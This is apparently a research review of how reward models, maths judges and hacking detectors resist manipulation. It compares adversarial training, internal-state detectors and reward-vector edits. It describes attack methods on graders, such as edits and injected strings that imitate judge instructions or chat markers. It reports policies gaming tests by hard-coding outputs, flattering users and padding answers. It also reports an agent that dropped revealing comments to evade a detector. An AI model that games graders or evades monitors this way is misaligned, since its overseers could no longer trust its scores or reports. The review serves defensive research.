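Training on gradient-guided swaps protected the reward model against small edits almost as well as training on small edits did. Small edits succeeded 73.7% of the time against the model trained on swaps, compared with 67.0% against the model trained on small edits. Training on small edits gave weaker protection against gradient-guided swaps, which still succeeded 88.0% of the time. Both attacks tend to produce garbled text, so each kind of training may partly have taught the reward model to give garbled text a low score.

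None of the methods did much to stop model-proposed swaps, the one family missing from all the training. Combined training lowered the swaps' success rate from 99.3% to 97.0%, which is seven more failures in 300 attempts. It also raised the average number of edits per attempt from 49 to 83. But Tamber and colleagues record a failed attempt as 512 edits, so if the averages include failures, successful attacks needed about 45 edits before the training and 70 after it.

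Model-proposed swaps leave the text fairly readable, so a reward model that has learned to penalize garbled text would be less likely to penalize them. A policy in training also tends to write readable text, which makes this the most worrying gap in the table.

Some of these successes may not be manipulations, however, because the success criterion compares only the scores and can't separate improvements from manipulations. Tamber and colleagues note that many single swaps that raise the score may be valid in context. In one of their examples, the swaps changed the end of a harmful guide until it warned that the material was dangerous and illegal. A reward model could reasonably score that version higher than the original, though not higher than a refusal.

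Surprisingly, training on inserted sentences also helped against other kinds of manipulation. It lowered the success rate of small edits from 93.3% to 85.0%, and attackers needed more model-proposed swaps (74). They needed almost the same number after training on small edits (71) or gradient-guided swaps (76). Since three such different methods protected almost equally well against this new kind of manipulation, they probably made the scores steadier in general. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase training may have worked the same way.

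### The same training on other graders

Tamber and colleagues repeated the experiment on two kinds of model that search engines use to score passages for relevance to a query. A retriever turns the query and each passage into separate lists of numbers and compares them. A reranker reads the query and a passage together and re-sorts the passages a retriever has found. An editing attack succeeds here if an irrelevant passage rises to first place.

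| Reranker trained against | Small edits (%) | Gradient-guided swaps (%) | Model-proposed swaps (%) | Inserted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.9 | 93.8 | 21.1 |
| Small edits | 75.6 | 95.2 | 90.7 | 23.0 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 85.2 | 88.3 | 91.4 | 21.8 |
| Inserted text | 96.2 | 100 | 95.9 | 0.20 |
| All except paraphrases | 80.8 | 94.5 | 92.4 | 0.32 |

Training rerankers on inserted text almost eliminated successful attacks of that kind but made the other three attacks slightly more successful. The increases were only about two percentage points, but they appeared for all three attacks at all three training strengths. These nine comparisons use the same passages and untrained reranker, so they are weaker evidence than nine separate experiments. Training on small edits also made rerankers slightly more vulnerable to inserted sentences.

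Training retrievers on inserted text had practically no effect on the editing attacks. Small edits succeeded 99.3% of the time, down from 99.7%, and both kinds of swap still succeeded every time.

Tamber and colleagues also calculated how consistently resistance to one attack rises with the strength of training on another. They used the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the order of the values. The correlation between training on inserted text and resistance to small edits was 0.64 for reward models, 0.07 for retrievers and −0.20 for rerankers. But a high correlation doesn't mean strong protection. For reward models, the correlation between training on gradient-guided swaps and resistance to model-proposed swaps was 0.72, yet at medium strength the model-proposed swaps still succeeded 97% of the time.

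The three kinds of model differ in task, size, starting weights and training data, so it's unclear why the same method helped one and slightly harmed another. A developer who hardens a new grader therefore can't assume that protection will carry over just because it did for a published reward model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related problem in policy training, where removing one bias from the reward can lead the policy to exploit other biases correlated with the one removed.

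The retriever results also show why Tamber and colleagues warn against small search budgets. Under a limited search, the strongest training on small edits cut the success rate of such edits against the retriever from 72% to 9%. When the search could test up to about 16 times as many candidates, the same training cut the rate only from 99.7% to 78%.

### Training two judges on collected strings

Li and colleagues studied judges that compare a maths answer with a reference answer. One was Omni-Judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that *Omni-MATH* (2024) introduced as an inexpensive judge for difficult maths problems. Its developers measured its quality by its agreement with GPT-4o, whose verdicts they treated as correct. Another was Qwen3-30B, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a judge.

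Li and colleagues used the short strings they had found by searching six general-purpose models, and each test string was again the entire response. They trained Omni-Judge on 265 strings found on Llama models and tested it on 572 others found on Qwen and Gemma models. They trained Qwen3-30B on strings from Qwen models and tested it on strings from Llama and Gemma models.

The families in this cross-family test are families of language models, not kinds of manipulation. Two strings that work the same way can therefore fall on opposite sides of the split if the search found them on different models. This makes the test harder than one that changes only the wording, but easier than one that holds out a whole kind of manipulation.

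Each judge trained on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were split roughly equally among bare strings, ordinary wrong answers, and strings placed inside a plausible sentence. Ordinary training drew strings at random from the collection. Balanced training first picked one of nine classes at random and then a string from that class, so each class appeared equally often.

The table gives averages over four sets of questions. A question counts as a false acceptance if at least one string in the collection passes.

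| Judge | Training | Known strings accepted (%) | Strings from other models accepted (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | None | 99.1 | 30.4 | 98.5 |
| Omni-Judge | Ordinary | 0.0 | 32.3 | 100 |
| Omni-Judge | Balanced | 0.2 | 10.0 | 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | None | 99.4 | 98.3 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | Ordinary | 3.7 | 0.4 | 99.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | Balanced | 3.8 | 0.6 | 99.9 |

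Ordinary training fully protected Omni-Judge against the strings included in training but gave it no overall protection against the others. The same procedure protected Qwen3-30B against nearly all the strings from other models. A developer who tested only the known strings would have concluded that Omni-Judge was better protected than Qwen3-30B.

The hardened judges accepted correct answers at high rates in this test, but those answers had the same simple form as the ones in training, a reference answer with at most a short phrase in front. The test doesn't show how often the judges would accept a correct answer within a longer solution.

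Omni-Judge's average also combines large changes in opposite directions. For strings from other models, ordinary training lowered the false-acceptance rate from 23% to 15% on MATH and from 62% to 40% on GSM8K, but raised it from 34% to 72% on MultiRLVR, which covers many subjects. Balanced training brought the rates to 14% on MATH, 7% on GSM8K and 17% on MultiRLVR.

### Why the judges responded differently

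Of the strings that succeeded on MultiRLVR after ordinary training, 99% worked by imitating the part of the judge's instructions that introduces the reference answer. Li and colleagues write that Omni-Judge's training strings did not include this kind, but their own class counts list two such strings among the 265.

Those two strings may explain much of the benefit of balancing. Each version of the training contained 1,666 bare-string examples. Random sampling would draw the two strings about 13 times in total, while balanced sampling would draw them about 185 times. The balanced judge was therefore trained much more on the kind of manipulation that defeated the ordinary judge. This result is useful for a developer whose collection is lopsided, but it doesn't show protection against a kind of manipulation missing from the collection, because balanced sampling can't give more weight to a class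 with no examples.

The two judges also had different weaknesses before hardening. Li and colleagues removed every test string that contained a special formatting marker, a speaker's role, a verdict, or a word that announces an answer. The unhardened Omni-Judge's false-acceptance rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, while Qwen3-30B's barely changed, from 98.3% to 94.5%. A single everyday opening remark was enough to make Qwen3-30B accept between 50% and 87% of wrong answers, depending on the question set.

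This suggests that Qwen3-30B had one broad weakness, a tendency to accept short responses that contain no answer. If so, almost any varied sample of such responses could teach it to reject the rest. After ordinary training, Qwen3-30B also rejected nearly all the empty responses that a policy submitted during reinforcement learning, which fits this explanation. Omni-Judge already rejected ordinary text without an answer. Its remaining weaknesses were reactions to particular markers and headings, so learning to reject one marker might not help it reject another.

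Li and colleagues give a different explanation, which could also be true. They think the rarer classes got too little training because the Llama collection is lopsided. In that collection, 44% of the strings imitate the markers that separate speakers in a chat, whereas no class makes up more than 30% of the Qwen collections. But each judge trained only on strings from its own model family, so the difference in results could come from the judge, the collection or both. Training Qwen3-30B on the Llama strings and Omni-Judge on the Qwen strings would help separate the two explanations.

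Model size may also matter, since Qwen3-30B is the larger model. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained text classifiers of many sizes to resist strings added at the end of the input. When they moved the string to 90% of the way through the input, the large models kept most of their protection, while the small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected, although they ran that test with only one training seed. Larger models may therefore generalize better to modest changes in an attack, but moving the string to the beginning was already too large a change.

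### Five, ten, twenty and fifty strings

Li and colleagues then varied the number of different strings in Omni-Judge's training while keeping the total at 10,000 examples. The set of five had one string from each of five classes, and the set of ten covered all nine classes. For comparison, they also trained it on the ten strings that had fooled judges on the most questions, and on the ten manipulations from Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

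| Strings in training | Known strings accepted (%) | Strings from other models accepted (%) | Correct answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, spread across classes | 0.0 | 1.3 | 83.5 |
| 10, spread across classes | 0.1 | 4.0 | 100 |
| 20, spread across classes | 0.0 | 12.5 | 100 |
| 50, spread across classes | 0.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 10 strongest | 1.3 | 98.2 | 100 |
| Zhao and colleagues' ten | 0.5 | 15.0 | 100 |

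With five strings, the judge accepted almost no manipulations, but partly because it was stricter overall: it also rejected about one in six correct answers. Ten strings gave the best balance between rejecting manipulations and accepting correct answers.

In the results for fifty strings and for the ten strongest, both judges rejected nearly all the strings from their training but accepted at least one string from another model on almost every question. Before any training, Omni-Judge accepted at least one such string on only 30% of questions. Hardening had made it far more vulnerable to these strings, and a test on known strings would not have revealed this.

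Li and colleagues conclude that covering many classes matters more than the number of strings. The fairest comparison is between the two sets of ten, because they came from the same collection and were used in the same training. Training on the ten strings spread across classes led to a false-acceptance rate of 4%, while training on the ten strongest, those that fool a judge on the most questions, led to a rate of 98%. The strongest strings may well resemble each other, so the judge plausibly learned very little from them.

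The rest of the table supports the conclusion less well. Five of the nine classes contain only two strings each, so a set of fifty can't be perfectly balanced. But the set Li and colleagues used was far less balanced than it had to be, because 41 of its strings came from just two classes, although the seven smallest classes hold 35 strings between them. The set of fifty was therefore both larger and proportionally less varied. Imbalance alone doesn't explain the failure at fifty, though Li and colleagues attribute it to that. The two largest classes make up an even larger share of the full collection of 265 strings, 87%, yet random sampling from it led to a rate of 32%, far below 99.9%.

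The ten manipulations from Zhao and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with the explanation. They are blanks, punctuation marks, opening phrases and headings. Li and colleagues say these cover six of the nine classes, but under their published sorting rule nearly all of them should fall into a single catch-all class for short ordinary text. If so, a set with very little variety by this measure gave much better protection than fifty strings from many classes.

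Chance is another possible explanation. Each row comes from a single training run, and the result can depend on the run's seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the examples. Li and colleagues also tried two automatic ways of grouping the strings, and sampling equally from those groups led to rates of 97% and 99.6%. Including the two versions in the earlier table, there are ten hardened versions of Omni-Judge. Four ended above 96%, and six ended at or below 32%. This split could mean that the choice of strings has a very large effect, as Li and colleagues believe, or that this kind of training sometimes fails badly regardless of the strings.

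They argue that the differences between question sets limit how much the seed could matter. But those differences measure how one trained judge varies across questions, not how a second training run would turn out. Repeating the runs would take little compute. Training Omni-Judge took 24 minutes on one graphics processor, so ten runs for each of the six rows would take 24 hours.

The comparison between ordinary and balanced training on the full collection has somewhat better support, because the gap remained (31% compared with 12%) when a repeated search produced 3,954 new strings. However, both sets of strings were tested on the same two trained judges.

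Li and colleagues repeated the sweep on a second judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that its developers had already trained to grade answers. Its false-acceptance rate stayed between 0.5% and 1.0% with any number of strings. They take this to confirm that the Llama collection caused the failure at fifty. The result does show that training on fifty strings needn't ruin a judge. But this judge's false-acceptance rate was only 1.5% before hardening, so it had little room to improve, and it differs from Omni-Judge in more than its collection of strings. Qwen3-30B, which started at 98%, would have been a better test of how many strings a judge needs.

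Li and colleagues wrote the rule for sorting strings into the nine classes after reading about 100 strings from the collection. The rule looks only at which markers and words a string contains. Two language models given only short definitions of the classes sorted the strings in almost the same way, with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.93 for each pair of sorters. This agreement shows that the classes are easy to recognize, but strings in different classes may still fool the judge for the same reason.

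### Variety against quantity

Tamber and colleagues' results partly conflict with the idea that variety matters most. The table compares their combined training with their strongest training on gradient-guided swaps alone, which used 32 times the medium penalty weight.

| Reward model training | Small edits (%) | Gradient-guided swaps (%) | Model-proposed swaps (%) | Inserted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
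| Combined, medium strength | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |
| Gradient-guided swaps only, strongest | 30.3 | 42.0 | 89.7 | 1.04 |

Stronger training on a single family protected better against all three kinds of edit, including the kind that neither model had trained on. Ordinary accuracy barely changed, at 62.8% compared with 62.9%. The combined training was better only against inserted sentences. A fair test of variety would compare the two at equal strength, but variety isn't the only way to get protection that carries over.

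Protection also depends on which kind of manipulation is used in training. Howe and colleagues found that training on strings from a powerful gradient-guided search also protected classifiers of every size against a weaker search. Training on random tokens protected much less against the powerful search, lowering its success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helping larger models less. This fits the pattern in the reward models, where training on gradient-guided swaps protected well against small edits, but the reverse protection was weaker.

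Large amounts of ordinary data may also help. Tamber and colleagues tested three published reward models that had trained on 26 million preference pairs and, as far as they know, no manipulations. Model-proposed swaps needed an average of 111, 180 and 118 edits to fool the versions with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, compared with 83 for the reward model with combined hardening, which had trained on far fewer pairs. The comparison is loose because a model that puts a wider gap between good and bad responses will take more edits to fool even if each edit has the same effect. The extra data also gave no consistent protection against small edits, which succeeded 57% of the time against the 3-billion-parameter version but 84% against the largest. Still, the swap results agree with the Master-RM results, where ordinary answers seemed to provide most of the resistance to later strings.

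Adding more examples therefore seems to help most when the new manipulation resembles the old ones or exploits the same broad weakness. Variety matters more when a grader has several separate weaknesses, as Omni-Judge probably does, because a thousand more examples that exploit one weakness may not protect against another. A developer with a large collection would probably gain more from a few examples of a missing kind than from many more of a familiar one. But the developer would first have to know which kinds are missing, and Li and colleagues' classes don't show this because they describe only the strings that the search had already found.

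## Do different manipulations share a detectable trace?

A detector can catch a manipulation it wasn't trained on only if that manipulation shares some feature with the ones it was trained on. The feature could be in the text, such as an admission in a code comment that the answers are hard-coded. It could also be in a neural network's internal states (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), either in the grader as it processes the answer or in the policy as it writes the answer. Li and colleagues' classes are based only on wording, so they don't settle whether such a feature exists. Experiments on internal states test this more directly.

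### A detector inside the reward model

Beigi and colleagues call their method Adversarial Reward Auditing. It trains an attacking policy and a detector against each other while the reward model stays fixed. The attacking policy tries to maximize the average of

$$R(x,y) + \lambda \log A(x,y)$$

minus the usual penalty on drift from the starting model. As before, $R$ is the reward model's score and $A$ is the detector's estimate that the response is genuine. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a response loses 0.05 if $A$ is 0.9 and 1.15 if $A$ is 0.1, so the attacker does best with high-scoring responses that the detector mistakes for genuine ones.

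The detector needs examples of manipulations to learn from, but some of the attacker's high-scoring responses may be good. Beigi and colleagues therefore compare each one with a preferred and a rejected response to the same prompt, and compute

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

$G$ is the amount by which the attacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the score gap between the preferred and rejected ones. $C$ measures how closely two changes in the reward model's internal state align, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and the other from the rejected response to the attacker's. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose the rejected, preferred and attacker's responses score 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, so $G$ is 0.5. If $C$ is 0.9, the attacker's response resembles a real improvement and $S$ is 0.05. If $C$ is 0.2, $S$ is 0.4, and the response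 is more likely to become a training example of manipulation.

After this contest, Beigi and colleagues freeze the detector and train a new policy on the reduced reward $R \cdot A^\gamma$. They study three manipulations: flattery (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), length padding (writing longer answers than the task needs), and code gaming (hard-coding outputs or altering tests).

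A detector worked well against the kind of manipulation it was trained on. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy, it cut code gaming from 56.9% to 18.4%, and the share of programming tasks solved on the first try rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. Retraining the reward model on the attacker's responses reduced gaming only to 32.3%. The reward model's internal state evidently contains information that its score leaves out. Among high-scoring responses, the average score was 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for manipulated ones, but the detector's average $A$ was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for manipulated ones.

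Beigi and colleagues then tested each detector on the other two kinds of manipulation. Detectors trained on flattery and tested on length padding, or the reverse, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, not far below the 0.79 to 0.82 of detectors trained on the same manipulation they were tested on. When code gaming was either the training or the test manipulation, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62, close to guessing.

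### Less gaming with almost no detection

The detectors reduced manipulation in policy training even where they could barely detect it. A detector trained on flattery had an AUC of 0.58 on code gaming, but gaming fell from 61.3% to 48.2% when it adjusted the rewards.

| Defense in policy training | Flattery (%) | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 347 | 61.3 |
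| Detector trained on flattery | 38.4 | 178 | 48.2 |
| Detector trained on length padding | 42.1 | 162 | 51.6 |
| Detector trained on code gaming | 54.8 | 246 | 19.6 |
| Stronger penalty on drift, no detector | 57.6 | 271 | 47.9 |

The last row comes from Beigi and colleagues' main experiment with Llama-2-7B, which had the same starting rates as the transfer experiment. Without a defense, its results were almost the same as those in the first row (71.8%, 346 tokens and 60.8%).

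Flattery and length padding probably share a trace inside the reward model, but there is little sign that code gaming shares it. The detector trained on length padding cut flattery to 42.1%, and the one trained on flattery cut length to 178 tokens, both far lower than with a plain penalty on drift. On code gaming, the flattery detector did only as well as the penalty, and the padding detector did worse. The code-gaming detector reduced flattery and length only a little more than the penalty did.

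Weaker pressure from the reward could explain most of the reduction in gaming. Even a detector that can't distinguish between responses multiplies every reward by a number below 1. If it returned $A = 0.5$ for everything, $\gamma = 3$ would cut all rewards to an eighth. In the training objective, this is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and raising the drift penalty $\beta$ eightfold, from the 0.05 that Beigi and colleagues used to 0.4. The empty response in the earlier example, which the starting model rarely writes, would then fall from 99.9% of the best possible policy's output to 0.07%. Real training stops well short of the best possible policy, so the actual effect would be smaller.

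A deliberately poor detector gives similar results. When Beigi and colleagues trained the detector on randomly chosen responses from the attacker, its average AUC across the three kinds of manipulation was 0.58. With Llama-3.1-8B, gaming still fell from 56.9% to 39.6%, while the drift penalty alone reduced it to 43.7%.

Some of the reduction could come from real detection. Genuine and manipulated responses with high scores differ by only 0.02 on average, so even a slight tendency to give manipulated ones a lower $A$ could change which of them earns more. The AUC may also understate how well the detectors do on high-scoring responses, which matter most in training. On these responses, detectors trained on the same kind of manipulation they were tested on wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine responses and missed 5% to 9% of manipulated ones. These error rates imply an AUC of at least 0.85, higher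 than the 0.79 to 0.84 reported elsewhere in the paper, so the two measurements must come from different sets of responses. A detector transferred to code gaming could likewise do better on high-scoring responses than its AUC of 0.58 implies.

Another training run could separate the explanations by shuffling the detector's values among the responses to each prompt. This would keep the average reduction in reward but remove any information about which responses are manipulated. If gaming still fell to about 48%, detection would have contributed nothing. Beigi and colleagues don't report such a run. They also don't report how helpful policies remained when the detector was trained on a different kind of manipulation, which would be a useful clue. In the flattery experiment with Llama-2-7B, the drift penalty lowered helpfulness from 77.4 to 67.8, while the detector trained on flattery left it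 at 76.8, so that detector clearly did more than weaken the reward.

### Removing directions from the scoring vector

If a reward model's internal state contains a trace of manipulation, developers could also edit the model so that this trace no longer raises the score. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) does this without retraining. The last layer of a reward model computes the score $r = w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, and $w$ is a scoring vector of the same length. *HARVE* changes only $w$.

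Liu and colleagues first assembled 1,203 pairs of responses, each with a good response and a manipulated one, in 13 categories. Some categories come from law and compliance, such as citing fake authority or deleting necessary caveats. Others are general, such as answering a related but different question. For each category they want to fix, they take the pairs in which the reward model prefers the manipulated response, average the change in $h$ from the good response to the manipulated one, and scale the result to length 1. This gives one direction per category. The edit is

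$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\, P\, w$$

where $P w$ is the part of the scoring vector that lies along these directions, or along any combination of them, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. With $\alpha = 1$, movement along these directions no longer affects the score.

Suppose the scoring vector has a weight of 0.8 on each of two perpendicular directions, and the edit removes the first. A manipulation outside the collection moves the internal state by one unit, partly along each direction. If its overlap with the removed direction (the cosine of the angle between them) is 0.6, it moves the state by 0.6 along that direction and 0.8 along the other. This raised the score by $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.12$ before the edit, and raises it by $0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$ afterward.

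| Overlap with the removed direction | Rise in score before the edit | After, with $\alpha = 1$ | After, with $\alpha = 1.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

A manipulation with no overlap works exactly as well as before. Even one with an overlap of 0.9 keeps about a third of its effect when $\alpha$ is 1.

Liu and colleagues edited eight reward models. For each, they targeted the three or four law and compliance categories on which it did worst, and then measured how often it preferred the good response. On targeted categories, this share rose by an average of 24.0 percentage points, from 62% to 86%. On the others it rose by 1.0 point, from 80% to 81%. (These averages come from the paper's main results table. Its text gives 21.1 points for the targeted categories, and describes improvements on the untargeted ones for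 all eight reward models, although the table has three declines.)

The general categories are the cleanest test on a held-out family of manipulations, because none of the removed directions came from them. Removing those directions improved performance by an average of 5.7 points on responses that answer a different question, but most of that gain came from two of the eight reward models. On polished writing that hides errors, the reward models did 1.1 points worse on average. So the directions removed for one set of manipulations overlapped very little with most of the others.

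Ordinary fine-tuning on pairs from the same collection had more even effects across targeted and untargeted categories. The better version gained 7.3 points on targeted categories and 2.2 on untargeted ones. But the fine-tuning data may have included pairs from some of the untargeted categories, so this is only weak evidence that fine-tuning carries over better than editing.

Liu and colleagues present a second benchmark, RM-Bench, as evidence of wider transfer. It tests reward models on chat, code, maths and safety, and its hard subset favours models that ignore style. The average score there rose by 5.3 points, and one reward model accounted for nearly half of the total gain. However, they chose $\alpha$ for each reward model partly by its effect on RM-Bench, so the benchmark wasn't a fully independent test.

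Liu and colleagues also looked for a component that the manipulations share. They estimated a general style direction by comparing long good responses with short ones, and its average overlap with the manipulation directions was 0.40. Removing only the style direction made the reward models 0.8 points worse on targeted categories. Removing each manipulation direction except its style component improved them by 5.3 points, and removing the complete directions improved them by 16.7. Liu and colleagues infer that style and category-specific features interact, but there may be a simpler explanation. An edit changes the result for a pair only if it shifts the scores by more than the gap between them. If the gap is 1, two edits that each shift the scores by 0.6 would change the result together but not separately. Under either explanation, developers couldn't fix many manipulations at once by removing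 style alone.

All eight chosen values of $\alpha$ were above 1, from 1.10 to 2.50, so the edited reward models penalize movement in the removed directions. In the example above, $\alpha = 2.5$ would turn the weight of 0.8 into $-1.2$. This might improve results on a fixed set of pairs, but a policy could then raise its score by moving the opposite way, for instance by adding needless caveats if the edit had targeted missing ones. Nobody has checked for this, because Liu and colleagues didn't train a policy with an edited reward model.

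### Policies that carry exploits to new tasks

A trace could also lie in the policy. If a policy that has learned one exploit then learns others easily, the exploits may have a common cause inside it, and a detector could look for that cause. Quan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Denison and colleagues for the claim that models may progress from gaming evaluations to tampering directly with their reward. *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks* describes another early experiment, in which training GPT-3.5 Turbo on datasets with exploitable scoring made it exploit held-out datasets 2.6 times as often.

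EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a more systematic test with 26 kinds of exploit in programming problems. Each kind has its own flawed checker, and a secure checker gives the true result. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples of 13 kinds and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the held-out ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS models still exploited about 25% of cases, but Qwen exploited less than 5%.

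The two models had therefore learned to find new exploits about equally well, but only one kept using them without being asked. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, so mainly the tendency to look for exploits carried over. Because Qwen and GPT-OSS differed, a developer can't infer from one model family how far exploits will spread in another. EleutherAI had earlier found that Qwen models learned exploits very slowly through reinforcement learning unless the prompt asked for them.

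*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating transferred from a small puzzle environment to more realistic programming tasks, on which all the models cheated more after training. The rate was highest for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, with 41% of its solutions that passed the visible tests confirmed as cheating.

Training a policy on one kind of manipulation can increase another kind, even when detectors don't transfer between the two. Beigi and colleagues found that training an attacking policy only on code gaming raised its flattery rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on flattery raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Training on length padding raised flattery only to 41.8%. Their detectors, by contrast, transferred well between flattery and padding but hardly at all between flattery and code gaming. One possible reason is that the detectors use the reward model's internal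 state, whereas the tendency to exploit is in the policy. Training on code gaming could also make a policy worse at defending correct answers, which would count as flattery here even without a shared tendency to exploit.

Two studies have found features of the policy's internal state that may be a common cause of different manipulations. *Breaking Bad* (2026) identifies a direction associated with tasks going badly. When the model reads a sentence about a test run, its activity along this direction increases with the number of failures but not with the running time in seconds. The paper reports that the direction has a causal effect on reward hacking. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a Llama model that Anthropic deliberately trained to exploit biases in reward models. An internal feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited these biases, and the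 feature came from the Llama model before this training.

A detector based on either signal might catch exploits that nobody has collected. It might also produce many false alarms, since tasks can go badly for honest agents too. A detector that looks for signs of failure would also miss any policy that exploits a grader when the task is going well.

### Detectors of code gaming on new shortcuts and new models

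*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector inside a coding agent on a kind of manipulation absent from the detector's training. The agent, Qwen3-8B, had to make a set of tests pass by any means. In one setting it could edit the tests, and 98% of its manipulations involved editing them. In the other setting the tests were read-only, so it could cheat only in its solution, by hard-coding expected outputs or treating the visible test inputs as special cases.

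Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors on the first setting and tested them on the second. All five used internal states from the same two layers to give every token a suspicion score, and they differed only in how they combined these scores. The AUCs below compare solutions to the same problem, so a detector can't do well just by recognizing which problems invite cheating.

| How the detector combines token scores | Editable tests, same kind as in training | Read-only tests, held-out kind | Read-only tests, after training on both kinds |
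|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight highest | 0.980 | 0.959 | 0.997 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.963 | 0.785 | 0.997 |
| Highest average over any 32 tokens in a row | 0.974 | 0.770 | 0.997 |
| Learned weighting | 0.990 | 0.671 | 0.997 |
| Last token only | 0.962 | 0.592 | 0.995 |

The detector that was best at catching altered tests, the familiar manipulation, was second worst at catching hard-coded answers, the new one. A developer who evaluated the detectors only on altered tests would have chosen it. When the tests were read-only, a rule that flags every solution that passes the visible tests had an AUC of 0.742. Two of the five detectors did worse than this rule, and two did only slightly better. The fifth, which averages the eight highest scores, had an AUC of 0.959, which is the strongest evidence here that altering tests and hard-coding answers share a trace.

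However, the trace might be fairly shallow. In 93% of the manipulated solutions with read-only tests, the agent named the shortcut in a code comment. Its internal state is probably distinctive just after it writes a word like "hardcoded", and a detector that looks for the few most suspicious tokens would find that state.

A later experiment tested how much detectors depend on such comments. Jiang and colleagues trained the agent with a penalty from a detector that used only word frequencies. By step 240, that detector's AUC on the agent's passing solutions had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14. The agent had largely stopped writing comments, and the detector gave 339 of its 344 manipulated solutions suspicion scores below 0.5. An internal-state detector that wasn't used in this training still flagged 96% of the manipulated solutions, so it must have relied on more than the comments. But it had been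 trained on both kinds of manipulation, so this doesn't show that a detector trained only on altered tests would have caught these solutions. A simple check for features such as expected outputs copied into the code had an AUC of 0.96 on the same solutions without using internal states.

Internal-state detectors also stayed accurate as the agent changed in response to penalties based on their scores. With a strong penalty from the detector that averages the eight highest scores, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 85.1% to 1.5%. Late in training, the detector's AUC on passing solutions was 0.94, but the uncertainty interval runs from 0.79 to 1.00 because the sample included only 36 cheating solutions.

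Accurate detection did not prevent cheating when the penalty was weak. Jiang and colleagues reduced the penalty to a twentieth of its usual weight in runs that included some problems with deliberately wrong tests. One internal-state detector then had an AUC of 1.00 on the agent's passing solutions, yet 95% of those solutions cheated. A cheating solution that passed still received a reward of about 0.56 after the penalty, compared with $-0.08$ for a solution that failed. In Beigi and colleagues' result on code gaming, by contrast, manipulation fell although the detector could hardly recognize it. A change in how often a policy cheats is therefore a poor measure of how well a detector recognizes cheating.

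None of these tests applied a detector trained on one model to a different one. The policies in training all started from Qwen3-8B, so their internal states remained similar enough for the same detector to work. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the detection study on Llama-3.1-8B, they trained new detectors on that model's internal states. The best detector using only internal states had an AUC of 0.94. The method therefore works on a second model, but this doesn't show that the two models share a trace.

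Detectors that read only text can be used on any model's outputs. Quan and colleagues tested six language models as detectors, without further training, on 5,021 outputs from six public datasets, and the best AUC was 0.96. The four strongest detectors that covered all six datasets were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets in which agents use tools over many steps, and the share of manipulations they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Those datasets also differ from the rest in task, length and format, as Quan and colleagues note, so unfamiliar manipulations may not be the main reason for the drop.

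Quan and colleagues also trained a detector on five of the datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Training raised the average AUC on five of the six held-out datasets. Most of the datasets overlap in the kinds of manipulation they contain, so this is an easier test than holding out a whole kind. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested three language-model detectors on software tasks that agents could pass only by cheating. With each set to a 2% false-alarm rate, the detectors caught fewer of the manipulations by models trained to follow a written constitution than of those by the original model.

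## How much depends on who searches for the weakness

A defense may face a determined attacker or a policy in training. Security researchers assume an attacker who knows the defense, can try thousands of manipulations and needs only one to succeed. Defenses for image classifiers mostly failed against such attackers. A policy in training doesn't plan an attack, and it can exploit a weakness only if one of its outputs happens to trigger it.

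Researchers disagree about which opponent a test should imitate. Li and colleagues exclude strings from gradient-guided search because they think a policy would never write them. Lyu and colleagues point out that a list of a judge's errors doesn't show which ones a policy will exploit. Security researchers answer that a longer training run or a more capable policy may find a weakness that today's policy misses. A defense can fail against a determined attacker and still work in training, but some graders have resisted a search and then failed in training.

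### Why many tries matter

Suppose each of the 572 unseen strings in Li and colleagues' test of Omni-Judge had a 1% chance of fooling a judge on a given question, independently of the others. The chance that all of them fail is $0.99^{572}$, or 0.3%, so at least one would work 99.7% of the time. If each had only a 0.1% chance, at least one would still work 44% of the time. A judge can therefore reject 99.9% of manipulated responses and still be fooled on almost half the questions by an attacker who tries every string.

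Strings that exploit the same weakness tend to work on the same questions, so real manipulations aren't independent. Li and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.3-70B, an unhardened judge. The string that had worked most often in their search fooled it on 32.7% of MATH questions. The top ten together fooled it on 61.5%, and the top 70 on 71.0%. If the other 69 had each worked independently on 5% of questions, the top 70 would have reached 98%. All 936 strings together reached 99.85%, because some of the weaker ones worked on questions where the top 70 all failed. Extra tries therefore help an attacker most when they differ from earlier ones.

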